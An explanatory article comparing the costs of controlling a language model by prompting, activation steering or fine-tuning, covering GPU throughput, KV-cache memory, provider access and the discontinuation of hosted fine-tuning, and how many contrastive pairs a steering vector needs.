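# What it costs to control a language model's behaviour by prompting, activation steering or fine-tuning

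## The three methods and the costs to count

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its makers fit billions of numbers, called weights, to a very large body of writing, then train it further to hold a conversation. An operator who deploys the model usually wants something more specific, such as a support assistant that discusses only one product or a tutor that withholds the answer until the pupil has tried. The operator can write instructions into the text the model receives (prompting), add numbers to the model's internal computation while it runs (activation steering), or train the weights further on examples of the wanted behaviour (fine-tuning).

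Prompting is the most studied of the three methods. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword search on abstracts from the main computational linguistics conferences and NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. For 2025, they counted 1,795 abstracts that mention prompting, 659 that mention fine-tuning and 188 that mention steering, up from 3 in 2020. Steering grew out of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, where researchers first altered a model's internal numbers to find out what those numbers did. It has a reputation for being inexpensive because it is said to need no training run, add no text to process and use a control that fits in a few kilobytes. Even if all of that is true, a service that uses steering can be expensive to run, so each cost needs to be checked separately.

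### What happens when a model answers

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table that turns it into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately and holds most of the weights. The layer adds its results to each list it received and passes the sums on. The lists at any point in the stack are the model's activations. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the last token's activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again.

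Attention accounts for much of the cost. For each token, every layer computes a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the closer a key matches, the more of that token's value the layer uses. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when new tokens arrive, so the server stores them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the server would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

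Generation therefore has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel, fills the cache and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each requiring a pass through all the layers.

### Why arithmetic limits prefill and memory reads limit decode

A graphics processor (GPU) holds the weights in its memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units each time it uses them, so either reading speed or arithmetic speed can limit it. The H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second and does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. (NVIDIA advertises twice as many operations, but that figure applies only to weights with a regular pattern of zeros.) The chip can therefore do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

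Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, compares decoding with that number. Each new token needs roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes. Decoding therefore does about one operation per byte, while the chip could do 295. When a server decodes for one user at a time, its arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory, and more efficient code cannot change that.

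Prefill reads the same weights once and applies them to every token of the prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 operations per byte, and now arithmetic is the scarce thing. (By the same reckoning, memory still limits a lone prompt of fewer than about 300 tokens, so a sentence added to a very short prompt takes almost no extra time.)

Measurements support this. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) read the hardware counters of an H100 variant while it ran four models, including Llama-3-8B. The main matrix multiplications kept the arithmetic pipelines 92% busy on average during prefill, and 9% busy during decode with one to eight requests at a time. Even the 9% overstates the useful work in decode, because the chip multiplies in blocks of 64 rows, a single request fills one row, and the counter counts the padding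 as work. For one of Llama-3-8B's multiplications, the useful arithmetic was about 0.11% of what the chip can do.

Servers avoid some of this by decoding many requests together. The GPU then loads the weights once per step for the whole batch, but each request still reads its own cache (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*). With contexts of about 8,000 tokens, Siavashi and colleagues measured 5.50 milliseconds per token for a single Llama-3-8B request and 1.52 milliseconds per token for a batch of 32, a saving of about 3.6-fold rather than 32-fold. Attention's share of the time rose from about 10% to 33% as the batch grew.

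A long prompt therefore adds arithmetic during prefill, then takes up cache space and must be read from the cache for every token of the answer during decode. Servers can reuse the cache across requests that begin with identical text (prompt caching), and hosted providers often discount the reused portion. Prompt caching removes most of the prefill work but helps less with decode because, according to Singh's analysis, sharing the cache frees memory but does not reduce cache reads.

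### The reference model

All the arithmetic below assumes a model with the shape of Llama 3 8B, whose weights are open, meaning anyone can download and run them. It has 8 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, and 32 layers. At each layer, a token's activations are a list of 4,096 numbers (the model's width), and the feed-forward width is 14,336. Attention runs in parallel units called heads. The model has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so four query heads share each set of keys and values. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives these dimensions.

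Newer models of similar size have much the same architecture as the 2024 model, even though 2024 is old by the standards of the field. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Ministral 3* (2026) has the same width, number of heads and feed-forward width, with 34 layers instead of 32. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and uses about an eighth more cache per token, according to *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026). Larger models need more memory. Llama-3-70B has 140 GB of weights and uses two and a half times as much cache per token as the 2024 model.

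| Quantity for the reference model | Size | Working |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 16 GB | 8 billion × 2 bytes |
| Arithmetic for one token | 16 billion operations | 2 per weight, leaving out attention over the cache |
| Activations of one token at one layer | 8 KB | 4,096 × 2 bytes |
| KV cache for one token | 131 KB | 2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 × 2 bytes |
| KV cache for 4,096 tokens | 537 MB | 4,096 × 131 KB |

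Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, list the same 16 GB of weights and 537 MB of cache per 4,000-token conversation for this model. The caches of about thirty such conversations therefore take up as much memory as the weights. If a batch contains more conversations than that, the GPU spends more of each decode step reading caches than reading weights.

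### Where each method acts

Prompting adds tokens to the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message in every request, and a few-shot prompt contains worked examples of the wanted behaviour. The added tokens leave keys and values in the cache, and every later token attends to them, so prompting, like steering, works by changing activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) analyses prompting as a form of steering and finds that popular steering methods poorly reproduce what a prompt does inside the model, but improve when the steering strength can vary from token to token.

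Steering changes the activations directly. At a chosen layer, the software takes the activations h of a token and replaces them with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, and α is the steering strength. The simplest way to find v uses contrastive pairs: two texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The researcher runs the model on many such pairs, averages the activations on each side and subtracts. Other methods find v by training it, or take it from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions.

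Fine-tuning changes the weights. In full fine-tuning, training may alter every weight matrix W in the model, and the result is a new 16 GB model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

W + BA

The rank is the inner dimension shared by B and A. A square matrix of the reference model has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million. At rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% as many. An operator can add BA to W before serving starts, and each request then needs the same amount of computation as with the original model. Keeping the adapter separate adds a little computation but lets several adapters share one copy of the model.

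*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts steering and weight training into one formula. A layer's basic operation multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant list of numbers b, the bias. Full fine-tuning can change both, LoRA changes W within the limits of its rank, and a steering vector changes only b. LoRA's effect on the layer's output therefore depends on the input, while a plain steering vector adds the same numbers at every token. This explains why the vector is so small and suggests that steering will fall short on behaviour that has to vary with context.

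| Control on the reference model | What changes | Memory it takes up while serving |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt of 500 tokens | The input | 66 MB of KV cache |
| Steering vector at one layer | h becomes h + αv | 8 KB |
| LoRA adapter, rank 16, on every layer matrix | W becomes W + BA | 84 MB |
| Full fine-tuning | W itself | 16 GB, in place of the original or beside it |

Parameter count is a weak guide to running cost. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that steering often uses a tenth as many parameters as weight adapters, but each decode step reads 16 GB of model weights anyway, so an 8 KB steering vector and an 84 MB adapter both add little. Size begins to matter when one server has to hold hundreds of behaviours at once.

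### The five costs

Five costs decide between the methods.

1. Access: what the operator must be able to reach. A prompt needs only the text input. Steering needs a way to change activations in the middle of the computation, and fine-tuning needs either the weights or a provider that offers training as a service.
2. Examples: the prompts, contrastive pairs or training conversations that somebody has to write, collect and check.
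3. Compute to derive the control: the GPU time that goes into finding the vector or training the adapter, including the layers, strengths and settings that turned out badly.
4. Cost per request: extra tokens, slower answers, or lower throughput (the tokens per second that a server generates over all its requests).
5. Engineering and upkeep: changes to the serving software, tests, and doing the work again when the base model changes.

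Most of these costs come before launch, but the cost per request continues for as long as the service runs, and upkeep recurs with every new base model. Upfront and recurring costs are usually compared by finding the break-even point, the number of requests after which a lower cost per request has repaid the extra upfront cost. If a control costs $500 more to set up than a prompt and saves a hundredth of a cent on each request, it breaks even after 5 million requests. A busy product reaches that number in days, while an internal tool may never reach it, so which method is cheaper depends on traffic.

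### The common view of which methods are efficient

Ostermann and colleagues state the common view most clearly, in a paper at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They rate eight families of methods on eight criteria, two of which concern cost. Compute efficiency covers the resources used in training and the effect on running the model. Data efficiency covers how well a method works when examples are few or noisy. A plus means the literature commonly demonstrates the quality, a minus means it systematically reports a limitation or cost, and a zero means the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task.

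| Method | Compute | Data | Main grounds for the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | + | + | No training; works with few examples or none |
| Full fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback | − | − | Expensive training; large datasets and human preference labels |
| Adapter layers (small trained modules between the model's layers) | + | − | Few weights to train; weak when data is scarce |
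| Soft prompts (trained vectors in place of prompt words) | + | 0 | Few weights to train; mixed results on data |
| LoRA | + | 0 | Low memory needs; standard LoRA needs about as much data as full fine-tuning |
| Steering by difference of activations | + | + | A forward pass yields the vector; 2 to about 100 contrastive pairs |
| Steering by optimisation | 0 | 0 | Training cost and data comparable to adapters |
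| Steering by dictionary (sparse autoencoders) | − | − | Costly training on billions of activations |

Ostermann and colleagues based their ratings on earlier papers, without running a new benchmark, and call their table "indicative rather than definitive". As an indicative summary of the literature, it is fair. It already weakens the general claim that steering needs few resources, because the three kinds of steering range from the best possible pair of marks to the worst.

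The compute column combines the compute needed for setup with the compute used on each request, which a budget should separate. Prompting gets a plus because it needs no training, but the model has to process the prompt's tokens on every request. Difference-based steering and LoRA get the same mark, although the first needs only a few forward passes and the second needs a training run. The minus for sparse autoencoders is right for anyone who trains one but too low for an operator who downloads one, and public collections exist for some Gemma and Llama models. The table covers engineering work only indirectly, through a separate usability rating. According to the paper, steering currently relies on custom implementations and manual tuning, and that work could easily be the largest expense.

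### Comparing costs at the same behaviour

A price comparison also assumes that the methods do the same job, and often they don't. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering with prompting across five categories of behaviour. Steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits and deliberately misaligned traits, but did much worse at imitating public figures. Across all trials, the steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence against about 88 for prompting, and 44.0 for relevance against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines.

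Some of that damage may come from steering too strongly. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight updates on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found similarly shaped curves in every case. As the strength rises, the model leans further towards the target behaviour until the effect levels off. Its answers are most coherent and relevant near zero strength and become less so as the strength increases. A researcher can therefore make almost any method look effective by ignoring coherence, or harmless by setting the strength so low that the method does little.

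Steering can't produce some behaviours well enough at any setting. The improved steering in *Steer Like the LLM* compares favourably with prompting on personas and on AxBench, a benchmark of steering towards particular concepts. But prompting remained stronger on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, because the more complex instructions exceeded what a push along a single direction can represent. If an operator needs the model to follow such instructions, it doesn't help that a steering vector takes up only 8 KB. A cost comparison therefore has to start by specifying the behaviour, the level required and the tolerable loss of coherence, and then include only the methods that meet those requirements.

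## Which methods your access to the model allows

Many operators can't choose freely among prompting, steering and fine-tuning, because they use the model through an account with a company that runs it, and the account allows only some kinds of request. An operator with only a text interface has to prompt, even if another method would suit the job better.

| What the operator has | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
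|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Yes | No | No |
| Token probabilities or logit bias | Yes | No | No, only a push on single tokens |
| Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model | Yes | Yes, within the provider's settings | No |
| Hosted training of an open model, with a downloadable adapter | Yes | Yes, usually LoRA | Only on another server that exposes activations |
| Remote access to activations | Yes | Limited | Yes, for research |
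| Downloadable weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The provider's own position | Yes | Yes | Yes, on closed models too |

### Text, token probabilities and logit bias

With a text interface, an operator can use system prompts and few-shot prompts, and can move both to another provider. OpenAI used to store customers' prompts as reusable objects, but said it would end the feature on 30 November 2026. Customers only had to copy the text into their own code.

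Some interfaces also expose the last step of the computation. Before the software picks a token, the model gives every token i in the vocabulary a score zᵢ, called a logit, and the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A provider may return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These help to measure the model's behaviour but don't change it. For example, a classifier's "yes" looks the same in text whether its probability was 51% or 99%. With logit bias, the customer adds a number bᵢ to the score of a chosen token, which multiplies the token's odds by exp(bᵢ). A bias of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which raises a token's probability from 10% to 45%.

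Logit bias is the closest thing to steering that a text service offers, since it also adds fixed numbers while the model runs. But it adds them after the last layer, to the scores of individual tokens. This is enough to restrict a classifier to "yes" and "no", or to keep a product name out of the answers. It is little use for controlling formality, which depends on thousands of words and on which of them fit the sentence. Support varies between providers and models, so operators have to check whether their exact model supports it.

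### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning

A hosted fine-tuning service lets the customer upload training conversations. The provider trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer a model name to use in requests, but not the weights. OpenAI ran the best-known service of this kind, and promised in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that "Fine-tuned models remain entirely under your control".

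On 7 May 2026, OpenAI notified customers that it was closing the self-serve platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could not create training jobs.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers cannot create them either.

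Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models. OpenAI said access would last until the base model is "deprecated", which caused some confusion because the company also uses that word for models that still work but have a shutdown date. Customers in the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* concluded that access ends on the shutdown date.

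OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the result for about eight days. The recommended replacement is GPT-6 Luna, which customers can only prompt.

Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini reached their shutdown date on 23 October 2026. According to a customer in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, only the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini were still open to tuning when the notice came. Very few of the models that customers trained on the platform will therefore remain available after January, unless customers can arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI says is possible in some cases. OpenAI announced the GPT-4.1 shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead, although another user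 in the thread had expected six months' warning, the minimum OpenAI states for generally available models.

OpenAI explained the shutdown in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. It said that models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors, that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses require fine-tuning. OpenAI is an interested party, but its argument is plausible for customers who tuned a model mainly to get consistent formatting. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, similarly says that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools, says that a few companies such as Cursor and Cognition train models more than ever, with their own specialists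 and GPU clusters, while everybody else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model they leave unchanged.

The argument is weaker for other customers. One customer in the forum thread about existing projects had tuned GPT-4.1 to play characters, because a prompt and retrieved documents did not produce a consistent personality. OpenAI's *Model optimization* also lists advantages of fine-tuning that have little to do with following instructions. Training can use more examples than fit in a prompt, shorten each request, and teach a small, inexpensive model to do one task well. A customer who tuned a small model to do one task may now have to pay for a larger one.

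### Tuning closed models at other providers

Google still accepts tuning jobs for its Gemini models. The code samples in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* train Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in May 2026. The customer can set an adapter size, much like the rank of a LoRA adapter, and gets an address to send requests to instead of a model file. As of December 2025, Google Cloud excluded supervised tuning from its service-level guarantees. A tuned model also learns to skip the written reasoning that newer models produce before they answer, which saves tokens on a narrow task but could worsen performance on a hard one.

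Google has also been slow to make new models tunable. In April 2026, a customer running a production service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro started the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. Google planned to shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June, and no Gemini 3 model was yet open to tuning. In another thread, *Allowlist request*, Dev_Team1 had run out of ways to improve the prompt for a real-time interview product and had a training set ready, but tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was in a restricted preview. The reply advised contacting a sales representative.

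Microsoft sets its own schedule for the OpenAI models it offers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), on the company's Foundry blog, gives existing customers until at least the end of September 2026 to train those two models. They can use the tuned models until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than at OpenAI. Customers can train the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini until Microsoft retires the base model, and can use the tuned versions for another year. These were the plans in February, before OpenAI's notice, so customers should confirm them before relying on the extra year.

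Anthropic no longer appears to have any model that customers can tune. It first offered the option in July 2024, in Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Bedrock is Amazon's service for renting models, and AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described it as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model at the time, was still the only Claude in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* in June 2026, and customers could tune it in just one region. But in that region, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Amazon had given the model "Legacy" status on 10 March, which rules out new tuning jobs, and it withdrew the model on 10 September. (Sawers still counted Claude among the tunable models in May, two months after Amazon had stopped taking new jobs.)

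On Bedrock, AWS still lists Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro and Nova Pro as tunable. The list also contains seven Llama models, but none of them accepts new fine-tuning jobs any more, because the Llama 3.2 models left Bedrock in July 2026 and Llama 3.1 and 3.3 became Legacy models on 30 September.

### Hosted training on open models

An operator can also pay somebody else to train a model whose weights are public. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and GLM 4.7 Flash, among others.

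Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, gives the customer more control. It trains LoRA adapters on open models such as Llama and Qwen, and charges by the token. The customer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer. The program calls a few functions, which Tinker runs on its own GPUs. One runs a batch of examples through the model and works out how each adapter weight should change, another applies the changes, and another generates text so the customer can check the result.

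The customer can then download the adapter and load it on any server that has the same base model and supports adapters. If Thinking Machines closed Tinker, its customers would need somewhere else to train, but they would keep their existing adapters. OpenAI's customers can take away only their training data.

### Who can change the activations

The blogger Sean Goedecke explains that people who use a model through a text service can't use activation steering because they have access to neither the weights nor the activations. He gives the example of GPT-5.5, for which only OpenAI could find or offer steering vectors. None of the tuning services above documents a way to add a vector at a chosen layer.

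Researchers can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs open models on shared machines and lets users read and change the activations remotely. *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists gpt-oss-20B and Llama 3.1 405B among NDIF's models. A researcher can find a steering vector there and try it at several strengths without owning a GPU. This is especially useful for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take up 810 GB at 16 bits, more than ten H100s can hold.

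According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free, and many scientists share its hardware, which belongs to an academic computing centre in Illinois. *NAIRR at 2 years*, published by NSF, the US government agency that funds the project, describes it as a service for American researchers. An operator could use it in a research project to test whether a vector works on a large model, but it isn't suitable for running a product.

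Few companies sell activation steering, and no large commercial host appears to offer it today. A host can do so, as the interpretability company Goodfire did when it opened a steering API for Llama models in December 2024, though that API may no longer accept customers. Software outside the provider's servers can rewrite the prompt or filter the answer, but it can't add numbers to the model's activations. Rotalabs correctly tells its users that steering requires access to the weights and can't be applied to models like GPT-4 or Claude through their APIs. Rotascale, a vendor with a similar name, contradicts this by advertising that its product Steer, which offers ready-made and custom vectors, "Works with any model provider".

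An operator can approximate activation steering on hosts that serve open models and let customers upload LoRA adapters. What an adapter adds to a layer's output, BAx, normally varies with the input x. But language models tend to have a few directions in their activations with very large values that barely change from one input to the next. At rank 1, A is a single row of numbers. If it picks out one of those directions, Ax is close to a constant c for every token. Setting B to (α/c)v then makes the adapter add approximately αv, the same as a steering vector v at strength α. The result is slightly worse than real steering because Ax varies a little, and finding a suitable direction again requires the weights. But the operator can develop the vector on a GPU rented for a few days and leave the serving to a host.

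A company that provides its own closed model can use every method on it, but such companies seem to prefer training. Goedecke, an outsider, writes that as far as he knows, Anthropic uses training rather than steering to make a model behave in a certain way, and studies steering for interpretability and safety. If he is right, this is some evidence against steering as a general tool, because these companies have the access that others lack. It is weaker evidence against steering for small jobs, since a company that already trains models all year spends relatively little to add one more behaviour.

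### The price of choosing open weights

Everyone else who wants to steer in production needs a model with downloadable weights, so they can't use the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

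Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6–7 months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and at about 7 months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI safety institute found a similar lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (August 2026). A lag of this size is tolerable for many purposes. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

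But the four-month figure describes the best open models, which are very large. The investor Tunguz says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The table below shows what it takes to hold the weights of some open models at 16 bits, assuming 80 GB H100s rented around the clock at $3 an hour each. The KV cache would need more memory.

| Open model | Weights | H100s needed | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
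| Llama 3 8B (the reference model) | 16 GB | 1 | $26,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 GB | 1 | $26,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 11 | $290,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6 TB | 70 | $1.8 million |

Storing Kimi K3 at 4 bits per weight would cut this to 18 GPUs and about $470,000 a year. An operator who only prompts such a model can pay by the token and share the hardware with other customers, while one who steers it generally has to pay for all the hardware, even when nobody is sending requests.

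Most steering projects will therefore use a much smaller model and lag further behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single consumer GPU match frontier performance within a year.

Ramp's experience is typical. Getting access to a model took only a download, and most of the work came afterwards. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the company wanted a tool that lets people steer a model towards chosen concepts. Ramp started with Qwen 2.5 7B, found it unstable and too limited, and moved to Gemma 3 27B on rented GPUs. It then tried 1,280 configurations to choose the layers and steering strengths.

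### How mistakes about access show

Teams usually discover a mistake about access late, because the early work can go well without the access they will eventually need. Suppose a team plans to steer a support assistant that runs on GPT-5.5. It develops a vector on a small open model, where it works well enough for a convincing demonstration. But a request to GPT-5.5 has no field for the vector. The vector wouldn't work there anyway, because it is specific to the model it came from. Rotalabs warns, for example, that a vector from Mistral won't work on Llama. The team can now put the behaviour in the system prompt, which it could have tried at the start, or move the product to the open model, which requires new hardware and another round of quality tests.

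Even with an open model, an operator's access depends on the service that runs it. Many companies serve Llama through a text interface that gives customers no access to its activations, as with GPT-5.5. An operator planning to steer therefore needs either the weights on a machine it controls or written confirmation that the host will apply a steering vector.

Problems with access to hosted fine-tuning often show up as a finished dataset with no model to train on it, as happened to Dev_Team1, or a working product whose model has a shutdown date and no tunable successor. Before collecting examples, an operator should check, for the exact model and region, whether the provider accepts new tuning jobs from new customers, when the base model shuts down, and whether the recommended replacement can be tuned too. Lists of tunable models are not enough by themselves because they can be out of date.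 Amazon's list still included Claude 3 Haiku in June 2026, three months after the last day anyone could tune it.

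## How many examples a steering vector needs

For behaviours suited to steering, 50 to 150 contrastive pairs are usually enough to determine the vector's direction. Choosing the layer and steering strength, and checking that the result works, can take several hundred more prompts. Some behaviours don't respond reliably to a steering vector however many pairs a team writes, so it is worth testing an early version before writing more.

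### From pairs to a vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used the standard procedure on Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has as many layers as the reference model and the same width. One of the target behaviours was a preference for small immediate rewards. A typical question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, as options A and B. The full procedure has five steps:

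1. Write the pairs. Both texts in a pair contain the same question. One ends with the letter of the impatient answer, the other with the letter of the patient answer.
2. Record activations. Run the model on each text and store the 4,096 numbers at the answer letter, after a chosen layer.
3. Average the differences. In each pair, subtract the patient text's activations from the impatient text's, then average over all pairs. The result is the steering vector.
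4. Choose the layer and the steering strength by trying several on prompts that played no part in step 3.
5. Test the chosen setting on prompts that played no part in any earlier step.

Braun used 250 pairs for step 3 and 500 prompts for step 5, and mostly avoided step 4 by taking the layer from earlier work and setting the strength to 1.

Because both texts contain the same question, the subtraction cancels most of what the model computes about dollars and weeks. It doesn't cancel the answer letter, so if the impatient answer were always B, the vector would partly represent the letter B. A team should therefore make each letter the impatient answer equally often.

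Vectors for behaviours that show only in longer answers take more work to make, because each pair has to contain two whole answers. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made vectors for traits such as expert-level explanation, to use while training a model. They let the model answer questions, kept the correct answers, and had Claude rewrite each one twice, once for experts and once for beginners. They allowed up to five attempts at each rewrite and dropped any pair in which a rewrite had become wrong or missed a threshold for style. Their 200 usable pairs per behaviour therefore took at least 400 rewrites.

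### Why a few dozen pairs can be enough

The procedure estimates an average, and its accuracy depends on how widely the differences scatter compared with the length of that average.

Suppose the differences have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the pairs are independent of each other. The average of n differences is then μ plus an error. The error's expected squared length is tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ), the trace, is the sum of the variances of all 4,096 coordinates. In so many dimensions, an error that spreads over many directions lies nearly at right angles to μ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the estimate is then about

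‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is the length of μ divided by the length of the estimate:

cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + ρ/n), with ρ = tr(Σ)/‖μ‖²

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ρ measures the scatter of the differences relative to the length of their mean.

| Scatter ρ | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs | 250 pairs | Pairs for a cosine of 0.95 |
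|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 28 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 83 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 139 |
| 24 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 222 |

With ρ = 9, going from 10 to 50 pairs raises the cosine by 0.19, and the next 200 pairs add only 0.06. At 10 pairs the cosine is 0.73, so a vector of length 1 has a component of about 0.69 in directions unrelated to the behaviour. That component can damage the answers without helping to steer them.

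Braun's data indicate realistic values for ρ. The individual differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that steered best, and more than four times as long for those that steered worst. The average squared length is at least the square of the average length, so 1 + ρ is at least the square of this ratio. ρ is therefore at least 3 for the best behaviours and at least 15 for the worst.

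The formula assumes independent pairs. If someone writes one pair and produces 99 more by changing the names in it, the 100 pairs provide little more information than the first one alone.

### What researchers have measured

Braun tested how steering vectors converge as pairs are added, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. For each set, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 at each size, and compared their vectors with the reference. For most sets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

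These figures are slightly too favourable, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which also has some error. The correction is to multiply the measured cosine by the reference's cosine with the true direction, which the formula gives as 1/√(1 + ρ/500). A set with a measured cosine of exactly 0.95 at 150 pairs would have a ρ of about 24 and a true cosine of about 0.93. The correction is small, so 150 pairs still look like enough for most of these behaviours.

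Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour instead of the angle. They plotted how expert the steered answers sounded against the number of pairs used to build the vector. The score rose steeply and then levelled off, at 100 to 150 pairs according to the graph's caption but at 20 to 50 according to the text beside it. They tested only this one behaviour. The higher figure is safer to plan with, and it agrees better with Braun's.

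Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found that 50 continuations that finished and 50 that didn't were enough to build a vector that made pruned reasoning models finish more often. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. Pruning had left these models prone to repeating themselves until they ran out of tokens.

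Collecting fifty examples of each kind can take a lot of generated text if one kind is rare. OpenThinker3-7B, with half of its weights removed, produced 1,432 continuations, and only 51 of them failed to finish. The finished ones had a median length of about 3,400 tokens, so getting those 51 examples took roughly 5 million generated tokens. Using a version of the model that shows the rare behaviour more often can help. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed to finish 14 of 824 continuations with half of its weights removed, and 140 of 512 with 60% removed. Nguyen and colleagues built that model's vector from the 60% version and used it at every level of pruning.

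### Why a stable vector may not steer

All of these studies measure how many examples it takes before the vector stops changing or its effect stops growing. A vector can stop changing after a few examples and still control the model's behaviour poorly.

Suppose 60% of a team's inputs need to be steered in one direction and 40% in the opposite direction. The average difference is then a short vector pointing in the majority's direction. A thousand pairs will estimate that vector almost perfectly, but it will still steer 40% of the inputs the wrong way, and raising the steering strength will move them further in that direction.

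Something like this seems to happen in practice. Braun measured how steering changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. On about a third of all test questions, steering shifted the scores away from the target behaviour. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the question set, and 50% is no better than chance.

The same ρ accounts for much of this. With n = 1, the formula gives the typical cosine between a single pair's difference and the true average as 1/√(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 for ρ = 3 and 0.25 for ρ = 15. Adding pairs reduces ρ/n and makes the average more accurate, but it does not change ρ, so the average fits the individual inputs no better than before. Braun found that sets whose differences agreed more closely with the vector had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Steering also worked better where the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped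 less along the vector.

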